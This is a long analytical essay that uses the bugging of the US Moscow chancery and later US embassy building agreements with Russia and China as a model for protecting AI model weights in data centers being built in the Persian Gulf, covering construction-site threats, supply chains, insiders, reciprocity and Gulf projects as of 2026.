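# US embassy construction in high-threat countries as a model for securing AI data centers abroad

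## Why a building abroad is vulnerable while it is being built

A chancery is the embassy office building where diplomats do their sensitive work. Every American chancery stands on ground policed by the host country, within reach of that country's laborers, suppliers and intelligence service. A hostile host government can compromise the building before any diplomat moves in. Soviet intelligence did this in Moscow, where Americans in the 1980s found listening devices inside the structure of their unfinished chancery. The United States responded with rules on who may work on such a site, where the materials come from, how they are transported and who inspects the finished building.

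AI companies now have a similar problem. American firms and their partners are building very large data centers in the Persian Gulf, and some of these may come to hold the weights of leading AI models, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without having paid to train it. The embassy rules are the most developed body of practice for building a secret facility among neighbors who may want to get in. They do not bind companies, but it is worth asking which parts a data center could use and what they would cost.

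### What the two buildings hold

A chancery protects speech, documents and codes. A microphone in a wall can pick up a conversation that nobody wrote down. Codes, meaning the keys and machines that encrypt the embassy's messages, can be more useful to a spy than any single document, because they let the spy read messages for as long as the keys stay in use. American embassies keep classified work in a controlled access area, the part of the building where only cleared Americans may go unescorted. The most closely held intelligence requires a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a separately accredited room or building.

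Different secrets also need different types of room. The U.S. Department of State's *Definitions of Diplomatic Security Terms* (2003) defines an "acoustic conference room" as an enclosure that keeps sound in but does not shield against electromagnetic signals. Such a room is safe for conversation but may be unsuitable for a computer.

*The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Brookings, lists specialized chips, proprietary software, training data and model weights among the contents of an AI data center. It names theft, sabotage and covert access as the main forms of compromise. Covert access would let an intruder watch or manipulate the AI systems. Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips are small enough to smuggle, while the Cerebras WSE-3 is much harder to steal.

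Training methods, meaning how a company made its model, also belong on the list. They may stay valuable longer than any one set of weights because they also help with the next model. Continuity of service belongs on the list too, since an outage alone can harm customers who rely on a data center, whereas an outage would not usually be considered the worst thing that could happen at a chancery.

The size of the stolen data also matters. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a set of weights takes up one terabyte and a hidden transmitter can send one megabit per second without drawing attention. Sending all the weights would take about 93 days, while sending a 256-bit encryption key would take less than a thousandth of a second. At that rate, a small device in a wall would be poorly suited to stealing the weights but well suited to stealing the key that decrypts a copy obtained some other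 way. However, a thief needs to copy the weights only once, whereas a bug in an ambassador's office has to keep working to pick up new conversations.

The nearest equivalent to a controlled access area would be a secure zone in the data center where staff and machines may handle unencrypted model weights. In a chancery, the sensitive area can be a few floors or rooms. A data center that runs a model has to load the weights into the chips that run it. Unless the hardware keeps the weights encrypted until just before the chips use them, the secure zone could include most of the computing hall, which makes it much harder to protect only the important part.

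### What is special about a building site

During construction the walls are open. A worker with a few minutes alone can put a device into a conduit or a concrete form, and the next crew will cover it. The device may stay for the life of the building, because finding it later can mean cutting into finished structure. Hundreds of outsiders have good reason to be on the site with tools and parts, and the workers change as one trade finishes and another starts. The site also holds nothing secret yet, so it is tempting to put off paying for guards and inspectors until the building is occupied.

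American law, by contrast, requires early checks. A 1987 provision in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, requires the secretary of state to certify to Congress, before work starts on a project, that its security is adequate. The U.S. Department of State's *Construction Security Certification Program* (2002), a chapter of its Foreign Affairs Manual, calls for at least two inspections of a new office building. One normally takes place when construction begins. It includes a technical surveillance countermeasures inspection, a specialist search for hidden devices and other technical weaknesses, and gives later inspectors a baseline for comparison. Where possible, there is another midway, once the building has its outside windows and doors. The final inspection takes place while the general contractor is still on site, when faults are presumably easiest to fix.

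That text is more than twenty years old, but the practice continues. In a December 2024 contract notice, *Construction Security Monitoring Services* (2024), the State Department sought site security personnel for overseas projects "with unique security requirements".

Unlike a chancery, a data center receives much of its valuable equipment late in construction, and the operator will replace that equipment within years. A tampered server therefore does not last as long as a microphone in a concrete beam. But the building's shell, power system, cooling pipes and cable routes remain in place.

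Another difference makes a large AI campus harder to defend than an embassy. The State Department inspects an embassy before occupying it, but an AI campus opens in phases, and its first halls can be running models while crews are still building next door. The dangerous period could last many years, and for most of it there would be something worth stealing close by.

### Four routes of compromise

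Most people imagine a device hidden in the structure, such as a microphone, a transmitter or a cable tap. The device needs power, a way to get the information it collects out of the building, and someone to install it. Construction can supply all three, since the person who hides the device may also run the wiring. In a chancery, the main purpose of such a device is to capture speech. Server halls are loud and few people hold meetings in them, so the more plausible targets in a data center are cables, control rooms and the places where staff type passwords.

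An attacker can alter equipment at the factory, in a warehouse or in transit. It still looks normal when it arrives, so the builder installs it as planned. In a chancery, the equipment at risk includes telephones, computers and alarm panels. A data center has far more hardware, and the risk extends beyond its servers. Power distribution units and cooling controllers also contain computers, and an attacker who controls them could shut the site down without accessing an AI model.

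Recruited insiders can defeat the security of both embassies and data centers. A host government can pressure its own citizens, or migrant workers whose visas it controls, and it can do so long after the building opens. An insider may photograph drawings, leave a door unlocked or copy a file. Recruitment can also be combined with other methods of attack, as when a recruited electrician installs a tampered part.

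Every working electronic device, even one that nobody has tampered with, gives off emanations, which are unintended electromagnetic, acoustic or electrical signals. Some of them can reveal what the device is processing. The US government calls this field TEMPEST. An eavesdropper doesn't need to enter the building and might pick up the signals with an antenna across the street, or from a pipe or power line that carries them outside. This is partly a construction problem, because builders fix the distance to the fence, the shielding in the walls and the path of every metal pipe, all of which are expensive to change afterwards.

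Controlling the materials and workers on a building site does not stop ordinary hacking, because an attacker can break into a company's network from another continent. It also does not stop a host government from using its courts. Brookings points out that governments may have lawful powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate, and that even close allies' legal systems do not always align with US interests. Money spent on construction security is largely wasted if these other routes remain easy to use.

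The public evidence on how much worse these risks are abroad than at home is mostly expert opinion. Before the current Gulf deals, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, quoted Yusuf Mahmood of the research organization RAND, who expected model weights to be "significantly harder" to secure in foreign data centers. Konstantin Pilz, a semiconductor researcher, agreed, partly because the United States has less ability to investigate and prevent theft outside its own territory. That reason seems sound, but neither of them quantified the difference.

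### The Gulf campuses in late 2026

The question became pressing in May 2025, when President Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build frontier AI data centers. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a ten-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi with five gigawatts of capacity, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. The Emirati AI company G42 is to build the campus, then operate it with American companies. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser, so the builder is not really separate from the host government.

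The war with Iran has since disrupted the plan. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged three Amazon data centers, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The campus will now probably become a network of sites across the country, some of them perhaps underground, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42 says work is going as planned. The first phase, a one-gigawatt, $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE, is under construction, and in late October EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still gave 2026 as the year for its first 200 megawatts. Saudi Arabia is further behind. Its state-owned AI company, Humain, wants 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 (Hancock, *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, 2026). Work has begun on 100 megawatts at Oxagon on the Red Sea, due in 2028 (MEED, *Humain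 and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work*, 2026). In October Humain also put out to tender a 100-megawatt data center in Riyadh, estimated to cost $1 billion (MEED, *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre*, 2026). The same month it announced a further 84 megawatts with Nvidia, including 50 for an unnamed American customer (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026).

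The US government controls these projects mainly through export licenses for chips. In July 2026 it let the UAE government and approved companies, including G42, buy advanced AI chips without a license, as Gulf Times reported in *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026). Saudi Arabia does not have that status. In November the US tightened the rules elsewhere. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a new license requirement for chips in data centers that provide significant computing to companies headquartered in China. These measures address who gets and uses the chips, but not who builds the data centers.

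Brookings argues that policymakers should ask which frontier AI assets and workloads can go to which countries, and on what conditions, rather than whether frontier AI infrastructure should ever go abroad. (The project has funding from Google.org, the charitable arm of Google, which builds data centers.) Brookings's framing seems right because even a company that does all its training in the United States has a commercial reason to send weights overseas. Companies can train a model almost anywhere, but they like to run it near its users so that answers come back quickly, and running it requires the weights.

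### Whom the embassy rules bind

By law, the embassy rules cover classified government facilities, not commercial data centers. The 1987 provision applies to foreign facilities for storing classified materials or conducting classified activities. The State Department's 2002 chapter applies it to buildings under a chief of mission, usually the ambassador, who has legal authority over US government staff and premises in a country. The department's current manual requires government personnel to get the chief of mission's clearance before they enter the country on official travel, but a private company's engineer needs no such permission. The standard for SCIFs, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *ICS 705-1*, likewise applies to the US intelligence community.

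A company's weights are a trade secret, and being valuable does not make them classified. However, the 1987 wording applies to facilities based on what they are for, and does not mention who owns them. If a US agency took over a hall in a Gulf data center for classified work, the certification requirement would seem to apply to that hall but not to the rest of the campus.

Much of embassy security law also concerns bombs and barely covers listening devices. After the 1998 attacks on the embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, Congress required new diplomatic buildings to stand at least 100 feet from the edge of their property, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Diplomatic Security, Embassy Construction, and the Role of Congress* (2024). Such a setback offers little protection against drones and missiles. The embassy practices worth testing on data centers are those that guard against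 espionage.

Scale is the other reason for caution. Congress provided $5.87 billion for embassy security in fiscal year 2024, which covers construction and protection for 279 posts. The $30 billion for one phase of the Stargate UAE campus is about five times as much. A project that large can afford a good deal of security, but it cannot quickly increase the number of builders with clearances.

Builders who do work under the embassy rules meet several further terms, roughly in this order:

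- Technical threat category: the grade, from I (highest) to III, that sets how strictly the United States must build a secure facility in a given place.
- Construction security plan: the project document that fixes who may work on the site, with which materials and under what watch.
- Cleared American guard: a US citizen with a security clearance who controls entry to the site and its stores.
- Construction surveillance technician: an American with a top secret clearance and building skills who watches uncleared workers for signs of tampering.
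- Non-inspectable material: an item that nobody can reliably check for hidden devices on site, so that the builder must buy and ship it under control.

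## How the Moscow chancery was bugged

American diplomats in Moscow had worked since 1953 in a cramped, unsafe former apartment building, and the Soviet Union wanted larger premises in Washington. On May 16, 1969, the two governments agreed to exchange sites, each on a free 85-year lease. The Soviets got 12 acres on Mount Alto, a hill in northwest Washington, and the Americans got 10 acres behind their existing embassy. According to *American Embassy Moscow*, an official history by the U.S. Embassy in Moscow, the United States had repeatedly turned down a site on the Lenin Hills as too remote. But taller Soviet buildings stood on all four sides of the central site, as Newsweek noted in *The Battle of the Bugs* (1987).

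### Terms that left the frame to the Soviets

The 1969 agreement allowed 120 days to settle the conditions of construction, but settling them took three and a half years. The Soviets first offered the terms on which other countries had built in Moscow, with a Soviet contractor in control of every phase. In 1972 an American team proposed splitting the work. The host country would supply the structural materials and build the foundations and frame. The owner would then direct the rest and choose its own materials, but still use local workers. It could bring in its own labor only for the interiors of the top four of the eight floors. Both governments signed on December 4, 1972, and also agreed to occupy their new chanceries at the same time.

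The plan was presumably to keep the secrets upstairs, behind walls and ceilings that Americans had finished, but the columns, beams and floors there would still be Soviet-made. A company that rents a finished shell from a Gulf developer and fits out its own server halls accepts much the same division of work.

Walter Stoessel, head of the State Department's European bureau, objected to letting the Soviets prefabricate parts of the building off site, according to Arthur Hartman, who succeeded him at the bureau and was ambassador in Moscow from 1981 to 1987. Hartman said the Soviet ambassador complained to Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, that the State Department was being difficult about an agreement Leonid Brezhnev wanted, and Kissinger ordered the department to sign. Hartman gave this account, mostly secondhand, in a 1999 interview published by ADST, an oral-history archive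 for American diplomats. Kissinger said in 1987 that he could not recall the details.

Henry Hyde, an Illinois congressman and the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, lists three reasons from internal documents for the State Department's decision to accept Soviet labor (Hyde, 1990, *Introduction to 'Embassy Moscow'*). If Americans built in Moscow, Soviet workers could come to Washington, where some of them might spy. Soviet labor might be cheaper. And the Soviets had built all the other foreign embassies in Moscow. The first reason was fair, though the department was weighing a few more Soviet spies in Washington against a whole building in Moscow. The third mostly shows that other countries had the same problem.

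Equal treatment was supposed to protect both sides, but the American project fell behind the Soviet one. The State Department let the Soviets start building in Washington in March 1977, but it had no construction contract in Moscow until June 30, 1979, when the Soviets' Washington housing was nearly finished. The department then let Soviet diplomats move into that housing. *The Secrets of Mount Alto* (Kessler 1987) dates this concession to 1980 and says that the Americans received some apartments, a warehouse and a recreation area in return. The United States had given up most of its leverage before the frame of its own building was up. According to Hyde, the Moscow contract also limited the Americans to nine supervisors on site, and sometimes only five were there.

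### What went into the concrete

The best public description of how the chancery was built is the National Bureau of Standards' *Report to Congress on the Structural Assessment of the New U.S. Embassy* (1987). Congress had asked the bureau, the government's measurement laboratory, to assess whether the unfinished building was structurally sound, not to look for bugs. The report describes an eight-story block, 41 meters square, on 1,092 concrete piles. Two American firms designed its form and chose its structural system. The Soviet contractor then did the detailed structural design, using a building system common in Moscow. So the Soviets decided where each piece of steel would go, and they also supplied and installed it.

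Most of the columns were precast concrete, 40 centimeters square and one story long. To make such a column, workers set a cage of steel reinforcing bars in a mold and pour concrete around it, which hides anything tied to the cage. When a crew pours concrete on the building site, an inspector can look at the cage first. But Soviet plants cast these columns with no American present, and the columns arrived as solid blocks.

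On site, the crew stacked the columns, welded together the steel bars that stuck out at their corners, and then filled the joints with grout and concrete. The finished columns ran from the foundation to the roof, with their steel connected at every floor. Because welded steel conducts electricity, this ordinary building method would suit anyone who wanted a wire or an antenna as tall as the building.

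Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012), which draws on congressional reports and State Department histories, describes how the Soviets altered reinforcing bars in the chancery to serve as transmitters and placed devices where steel beams met. Inside one wall, inspectors found a power source shaped like a bow tie, which they called "batwing". A Wall Street Journal story from April 1987, *U.S. Suspected Embassy Spying for Years*, reported that the Soviets had wired reinforcing bars together into a giant antenna.

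*Soviets' elaborate bug network makes embassy 'listening device'* (Gertz, 1987), a Washington Times article, gives the fullest list of the bugs, based on interviews with unnamed officials. They described simple microphones throughout the thousands of floor planks and coaxial cable, the kind that carries video, inside prefabricated columns. About 500 metal frames that held bricks to the outside of the building formed part of an electronic network. The officials said certain steel beams could pick up conversations above or below them, or even the slight vibrations of a code machine.

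The workers had also thrown wrenches, pipes and loose diodes into the concrete. Diodes, small electronic parts that let current flow one way, made excellent decoys. The nonlinear junction detector, a standard tool for finding bugs, sends out microwaves and picks up the distinctive echo that semiconductors return, even when a device is switched off. A loose diode worth a few cents returns much the same echo as a microphone circuit, so searchers have to open up a column to find out which it is. Some of the junk may have been ordinary litter, however. Hartman recalled that a couple of suspicious objects turned out to be old cigarette packets.

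The Soviets' responsibility for the bugging is no longer in doubt, because in December 1991 the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, handed the American ambassador a file of plans and a case of devices. The technical details are less certain. The US government kept them classified, and the officials who described them to reporters in the spring of 1987 did so during a fight over whether to demolish the building. Even in 1999, Hartman doubted that American intelligence knew exactly how the system was meant to work.

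Data center builders also like prefabricated parts because they save months. The closest match to a Moscow column is probably a factory-assembled power room or cooling unit. It arrives sealed, contains its own computers, and goes into service after little more than a check that it runs.

### Washington and Moscow side by side

While Soviet crews were building the US chancery in Moscow, American crews were building the Soviet embassy on Mount Alto in Washington. The two projects are unusually comparable because they came out of the same agreement and each host government wanted to bug the other's building. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987) describes how each country protected its own site. The table is based on the report's findings, with the number of workers per watcher added.

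| | Soviet embassy in Washington | American embassy in Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| Drawings | Mostly said just "office area"; the Soviets changed them without warning during bidding | Named nearly every office, which showed where the sensitive rooms would be |
| Concrete | Poured on site only | Precast parts from Soviet plants, with no American supervision there |
| Materials | Soviets inspected everything before use and often stopped work over a question | Looser inspection, which gave way to the schedule |
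| Watchers | About 30 for 100 workers | 20 to 30 for 600 to 800 workers |
| Workers per watcher | About 3 | 20 to 40 |
| Site control | Strict badges, a fixed daily work plan, cameras inside and out | No effective badge system; sensors and cameras soon failed in "mishaps" |

The American watchers were Seabees, members of the Navy's construction force. Each had between six and twelve times as many workers to watch as a Soviet watcher in Washington did. To match the Soviet ratio, the United States would have needed 180 to 240 of them. (Hyde's limit of nine supervisors seems to refer to a different group, perhaps the people managing the contract.)

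Kessler gives a very different number for Washington. He says eight Soviets were assigned to observe construction on a site with 200 to 300 men, or one watcher for every 25 to 38 workers, which is much the same as in Moscow. The Senate committee's figure is probably better because it took testimony from intelligence officials, and Kessler's eight may not include guards. But even if Kessler is right, the Soviets still did far better than the Americans, which suggests that control of the materials mattered more than the number of watchers. More Seabees at the Moscow site could not have seen inside columns that had hardened at a plant across town.

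The Soviets became strict after finding American bugs, one of them in a toilet partition delivered to the site. They wanted to inspect all material thoroughly and to have at least a day's notice of each delivery. An interpreter had to persuade them that bags marked "mortar" were the "cement" they were expecting. They X-rayed all the structural steel, which cost an extra $50,000, and had the windows and door frames taken apart and reassembled for $180,000. They ordered solid marble slabs two inches thick instead of the usual thin marble glued to a backing, because the glue could conceal a bug. A painter who painted a hammer and sickle on a wall while cleaning a brush was off the site within the hour.

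Kessler reports that even with these precautions, the Soviet embassy cost $65 million and finished on time, within half a percent of its budget. The X-rays and the work on the windows together came to about a third of one percent of the cost. That figure understates what security cost, because it leaves out the watchers' wages and the more expensive marble, but it suggests that inspecting materials can be cheap compared with the building. Inspection was also effective, by Hartman's account. American agencies had put small microphones in bricks around the Soviet building, and Hartman believed that the Soviets found every one.

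Drawings for a data center could be just as vague, at almost no cost. Builders need to know how much power and cooling a hall requires, but most of them do not need to know which hall will hold model weights. In Moscow, even the design team was a weak point, because the American contractor employed a Soviet émigré as a design engineer. The engineer returned to the Soviet Union soon after finishing the work, and investigators never established whether the engineer had been working for the KGB.

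The Soviet ratio of three watchers for every ten workers would be much harder to copy. If a large campus had 5,000 workers on site, it would need 1,500 people to watch them.

### The plan to find the bugs later

The Americans expected the Soviets to bug the chancery and believed they could deal with the bugs afterwards. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence attributes this belief to the American intelligence agencies. A senior State Department official told Newsweek that the department had also assumed it could "rectify whatever the Soviets had done" once it took control of the building. Hartman recalled that the builders thought special secure rooms inside the chancery would be protection enough and did not consider that the rooms themselves might be compromised.

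James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary whom the State Department had asked to study the building, told a Senate committee in June 1987 that this confidence came from a time when Soviet technology was far enough behind that Americans could detect and neutralize Soviet devices. He thought that by the 1980s the gap had closed and the Soviets had been ahead in some areas.

An older case also gave reason for doubt. For years a carved wooden Great Seal, a gift from the Soviets, had hung in the ambassador's Moscow residence with a microphone inside it. The microphone gave off no signal until someone outside the building beamed one at it, and the standard detectors of the day had missed it. Hyde argues that this case alone should have been warning enough. That seems right, although American searchers had found more than 100 similar bugs in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe by 1960, and that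 record could have made them overconfident.

The plan failed first because of where the devices were. Searchers can't pull a microphone out of a column supporting several floors and patch the hole, as they can with a plaster wall. Officials told Gertz that many of the devices sat in major load-bearing parts, where tampering could weaken the whole structure. *Embassy Moscow* (Hyde, 1990) reports that engineers became worried about the building's strength after earlier removals, and that further searching had become too slow and expensive. These devices were on the lower five floors, and the best-hidden ones were probably higher up, where the sensitive work would have been.

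The Soviets had also planned for some of their devices to be found. Victor Sheymov, a KGB officer who defected to the United States in 1980, described several rounds of bugging. The first devices would go into the concrete and steel. Next, the KGB would tunnel to the foundations and use channels in the building's design to send microphones and cameras up to the top floor whenever it liked. More devices would arrive later in furniture and equipment. Because there were so many overlapping systems, the Americans could find one and learn little about the rest. Hyde suggests that the KGB might have let them find a few so that they would stop looking.

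The search also started late. When an American team began X-raying the concrete in 1983, the entire Soviet workforce walked out, calling the X-rays a health hazard. Work later resumed. The inspection began in earnest only after the Americans had closed the site in 1985, when the building's frame was already finished. Teams worked around the clock, often without heat or light, and in silence in case some of the bugs were live.

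The National Bureau of Standards had a milder version of the same difficulty. Its engineers found that some of the joints between columns were missing grout, a defect that cut their strength by as much as 56 percent in laboratory tests. A few of the gaps were visible, but others were behind a neat surface layer of concrete, and the engineers found them only by drilling a hole and looking in with a borescope, a thin viewing tube. A deliberately hidden device will be harder to find than missing grout.

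The same engineers considered the building's structural faults modest and estimated that repairs would cost about $1.46 million at Washington prices. The Senate committee still voted 15 to 0 for a report that recommended demolition. William Cohen, the committee's vice-chairman, said it would take two to five years just to learn whether anyone could neutralize the devices, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Spying. Panel: quit Moscow embassy*. Nobody could promise that a search had found everything, so the government could not use a basically sound building for its main purpose. Americans eventually rebuilt the top of the building, which opened in 2000.

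A plan to find and remove bugs after construction is somewhat less likely to fail for a data center than for an embassy. People talking in a room can't encrypt their speech, so a bug that survives the search picks up everything they say. A tap on an encrypted cable yields little without the key, and operators eventually replace suspect servers anyway. Encryption and server replacement help little in rooms where staff type passwords or where the model weights are unencrypted, so the walls and wiring of those rooms most need watching from the first day of construction.

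### When the Americans knew

Accounts of the scandal give at least three dates for the first detection of the bugs. The Senate committee's report itself cites warnings "as early as 1979" in one place and indications "as early as 1982" in another. The dates are compatible because they refer to different kinds of evidence.

- **1979.** Robert Lamb, the assistant secretary of state responsible for diplomatic security, told a House subcommittee in April 1987 that officials had known of bugging since 1979. Construction staff had passed on information about bugs that were coming in, according to The Press' *U.S. knew embassy was being bugged* (1987), a New Zealand newspaper report of the hearing. The contract dates only from the middle of that year, so these can hardly have been findings about the finished frame.
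- **1980.** Sheymov told the Americans what the KGB planned to do and urged them to stop. This was about six months after work had begun on the foundations.
- **1982.** The first independent confirmation arrived. Gertz's officials credit special imaging equipment. The National Security Agency, which protects American government communications, also sent a team to Moscow that year.
- **1985.** Tests finally produced evidence strong enough to persuade the government to act. On August 17 the acting American project director told the Soviet contractor to suspend all work on the chancery, which was about 65 percent complete.
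- **Late 1986.** Searchers took the first devices out of columns and floor planks, which gave them what one official called "hard evidence".

So the Americans suspected bugging in 1979, had an insider's account of the plan in 1980 and had physical signs of it in 1982. (Gertz says that the Soviet workers left the site in August 1982, but this must be a slip for 1985. The GAO's *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1990), a fact sheet from Congress's auditors, dates the lockout to August 1985.)

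The delay mattered because construction continued. When Sheymov gave the warning, there was little more than a foundation, and the Americans could still have refused the precast parts. The frame was complete by June 1982 and the outer walls by November 1983, so some of the metal frames and wired bricks on Gertz's list probably went in after the 1982 confirmation. It was reasonable to want a second source, since a defector can be mistaken or lying, but it is much harder to defend letting Soviet workers continue for three more years after that source had turned up.

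Any company building abroad could face the same choice. Its first warning will probably be ambiguous, such as a broken seal or a tip that an intelligence service refuses to explain, and stopping work might cost millions of dollars a day. It would help to decide before construction starts what evidence is enough to halt a concrete pour or reject a shipment, and who can give the order.

### Whose fault it was

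The Heritage Foundation's *The Crisis of Security at State* (1989), a hostile critique by a conservative think tank, quotes Lamb's testimony in the State Department's defense that officials had expected the Soviets to bug the building and "had a strategy for finding it". Lamb said the department had not foreseen that the Soviets would use the structure itself. This defense has some merit for 1972, when almost nobody outside the KGB seems to have foreseen it, but it is a poor one for the years after 1980, because Sheymov had by then told American intelligence about the beams and the concrete. Lamb also admitted that the Americans supervising the Soviet workers had lacked security clearances until the end of 1986, more than a year after those workers had left.

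Two reasons have been given for using precast concrete. Heritage reports that American officials believed the Soviets' claim that their building practice did not allow concrete to be poured on site. But the National Bureau of Standards found that crews had poured some of the chancery's floor slabs in place, including most of the eighth floor, so pouring on site was at least possible. Limits on construction spending also helped lead to prefabrication, according to former intelligence officials cited in *Embassy Security* (Engelberg, 1987).

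If so, it was a bad bargain. The GAO's *Overseas Construction* (1987) reports that Congress had appropriated $192 million for the whole complex, against an original estimate of $75 million to $100 million. The GAO's *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1987) attributes the increase to inflation, added requirements, security changes and delays by the Soviet contractor, which lacked skilled workers and failed to deliver materials on time. The security changes were the most expensive revisions. The late deliveries may also have weakened inspections, because people running a project that is already behind schedule have less patience for inspectors who want to stop and look inside things.

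Hyde blames the State Department's culture most of all, arguing that diplomats gain by being open and keeping relations smooth, so they treat security as a nuisance and do not promote the people who provide it. Hyde was a Republican critic of the department with a case to make, and some of the evidence is about other matters, such as Soviet staff at the old embassy. But Hyde criticizes the intelligence agencies almost as strongly, for believing that nobody could beat them at bugging, and concludes that both failings probably played a part. Lincoln Faurer, who had run the National Security Agency in the early 1980s, accepted a share of the blame, telling Engelberg, "We did not keep screaming and screaming."

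Schlesinger traced the fault to the earlier terms of construction. He argued that anyone who let the Soviets cast columns and beams off site had presented them with "too much temptation for them to resist", and had mainly themselves to blame. This explanation is the most convincing. Better guards or better relations between agencies might have brought the stop order a few years earlier, but after 1972 the Americans would still have been inspecting a frame that the Soviets had made out of their sight.

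Hartman complained that when he became ambassador, nobody in Washington was bringing the builders together with the intelligence agencies. He went from the FBI to the CIA until a committee took up the problem. These offices all belonged to one government, whereas the developer, chip owner and model weight owner in a Gulf data center may be separate companies, and the developer may have close ties to the host government. Unless their contracts say otherwise, the company with the most to lose from a compromised column or power unit might have no right to visit the factory that makes it.

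## Agreeing building terms and legal protection with the host government

A company can visit a factory or stop customs officers from opening its crates only if someone has negotiated the right to do so. The best time to negotiate is before construction starts, because after that, delay usually hurts the owner more than the host. The 1972 Moscow agreement let the Soviets build the frame of the US chancery. The United States later got much better terms, in Moscow in 1992 and for Beijing in 2003.

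### What the two sides have to settle

The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations requires a host government to help foreign missions obtain premises but does not specify who may build them. Governments that distrust each other therefore sign separate building agreements. Britain and the Soviet Union planned such an agreement when they exchanged embassy sites. The text of their treaty from Britain's foreign ministry, FCDO (1987), leaves the terms for the construction period to a "Building Agreement" and the leases to another document.

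P.K. Bagchi, who directed the Beijing embassy project for the State Department, told the construction magazine ENR that the talks with China covered permits, fees, the status of construction workers and ways to bring materials into the country. A builder would want answers on at least these points:

- **Workers:** whether the owner may bring its own, for which parts of the building, and how quickly the host must issue their visas.
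- **Worker status:** whether the local police can arrest them.
- **Materials:** whether the owner may import them or has to buy them locally.
- **Customs:** whether officials may open crates, and whether the owner's staff can stay with the cargo while they do.
- **Permits:** which drawings the host's planners get to see. Vague drawings on the building site are of little use if a detailed set is sitting in a government office.
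- **Local inspectors:** how much notice they must give and who escorts them. A fire inspector who can enter any room alone could also plant a device there.

### Moscow in 1992 and Beijing in 2003

The new Moscow terms followed long negotiations with the Soviet Union and then Russia. On June 15, 1992, the United States and Russia signed a supplement to the old agreement. According to the U.S. Embassy in Moscow, it let Americans build the chancery with American materials, to a design that Americans controlled. Two days later, the two governments signed a memorandum on settling "the problem of the new embassy administrative buildings in Washington and Moscow", as the U.S. State Department's *Treaties in Force 2006* (2006) lists it, so they evidently still regarded the two buildings as one problem.

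The United States could bargain with access to the Soviets' own compound in Washington. It had forbidden them to move in after finding the bugs, as The Moscow Times' *U.S. Embassy Hiring Russians* recounts. The ban mainly affected the offices, since the Soviets already had the housing. The two countries had promised in 1972 to occupy their compounds at the same time, which gave the Americans a good argument for the ban. It is hard to know how much this leverage achieved, because the Soviet Union had collapsed six months before the supplement and Russia had other reasons to want good relations.

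It was also slow. Nearly seven years passed between the US order to stop work and the new terms, and almost eight more before the Americans could occupy the building in May 2000. Congress caused part of the second delay by withholding the $240 million it had provided in fiscal years 1992 and 1993 until it approved a detailed plan in October 1994.

Beijing is a better test of reciprocity because China was not collapsing. On November 17, 2003, the two governments signed an agreement covering "new embassy complexes in Washington and Beijing" (Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith, *Executive Agreements Database, Statement Concerning the Agreement with China*). Bagchi said the two governments negotiated every aspect of project planning together because China was building in Washington at the same time.

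The United States and China both wanted to build their embassies with their own workers, and each won the right to do so. Dawn's *US, China work on spy-proof embassies* (2006), a story from the news agency AFP, reports that about 500 American workers were in Beijing and a similar number of Chinese workers were in Washington. According to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing plans its new Washington embassy colossus*, China sent its workers mainly to keep out listening devices and planned to house them in the United States for nearly three years.

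The workers' legal status was almost as important. A State Department spokesman told AFP that both countries would treat long-term workers as administrative and technical staff of the embassy, with the appropriate immunities. Under the Vienna Convention, the host cannot arrest or prosecute foreign staff in this category, although it can expel them. Chinese police therefore could not threaten an American welder with prison to get a favor, a protection that a contractor's welder working on a data center in Abu Dhabi does not have.

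### How each side could hold up the other

Leaked American cables describe the negotiations over the next big project, a consulate in Guangzhou. In December 2008 Li Chao, a Chinese foreign ministry official, refused to sign the building terms unless the 2003 agreement covered the permits, shipments and visas for renovating China's old chancery in Washington. Li considered this as important to China as "visual control" of construction materials was to the United States, according to the U.S. Embassy Beijing's *DCM Urges MFA to Sign COCA II Agreement* (2008). "Visual control" presumably meant that Americans could keep their cargo in sight on its way to the site.

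The Americans could help with visas and shipping, but not as easily with permits. The US government did not own the land under the old chancery, so the State Department could hardly exempt it from the city's permit laws. Li called those laws an "excuse". Meanwhile, the construction bids for Guangzhou were close to expiring, and the Americans worried about losing the funding.

In February 2009 the United States, unable to give China equal rights in Washington, offered instead to give up some of its own rights on an annex to the Beijing embassy, according to the U.S. Embassy Beijing's *MFA Agrees to Review and Comment on COCA I Side Letter* (2009). The embassy's *Charge Delivers Revised COCA II Agreement to Chinese MFA* (2009) reports that Li replied a week later that China had overcome its own local laws to allow visual control, and suggested that the United States could do the same.

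The two countries signed an agreement on August 20, nearly eight months after Li's refusal. According to China Daily's *US, China sign agreement on diplomatic facilities* (2009), it covers construction, renovation and demolition at both embassies, at China's mission to the United Nations and at five consulates in each country.

The cables suggest that reciprocity can secure terms that a host's ordinary law would not allow. They also show that it led to months of delay and an American offer to accept weaker rights in Beijing. Both countries' general rules also provide for reciprocity. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lets missions acquire chancery property "on the basis of reciprocity". In the United States, the Foreign Missions Act lets the State Department set the terms on which foreign governments get benefits such as chancery land, according to a document from NCPC, the federal planning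 agency for Washington.

Reciprocity also lets governments respond in proportion. If China held up a crate in Beijing, the United States could hold one up in Washington, and neither government had to threaten the whole relationship.

### Chips and investment as bargaining power

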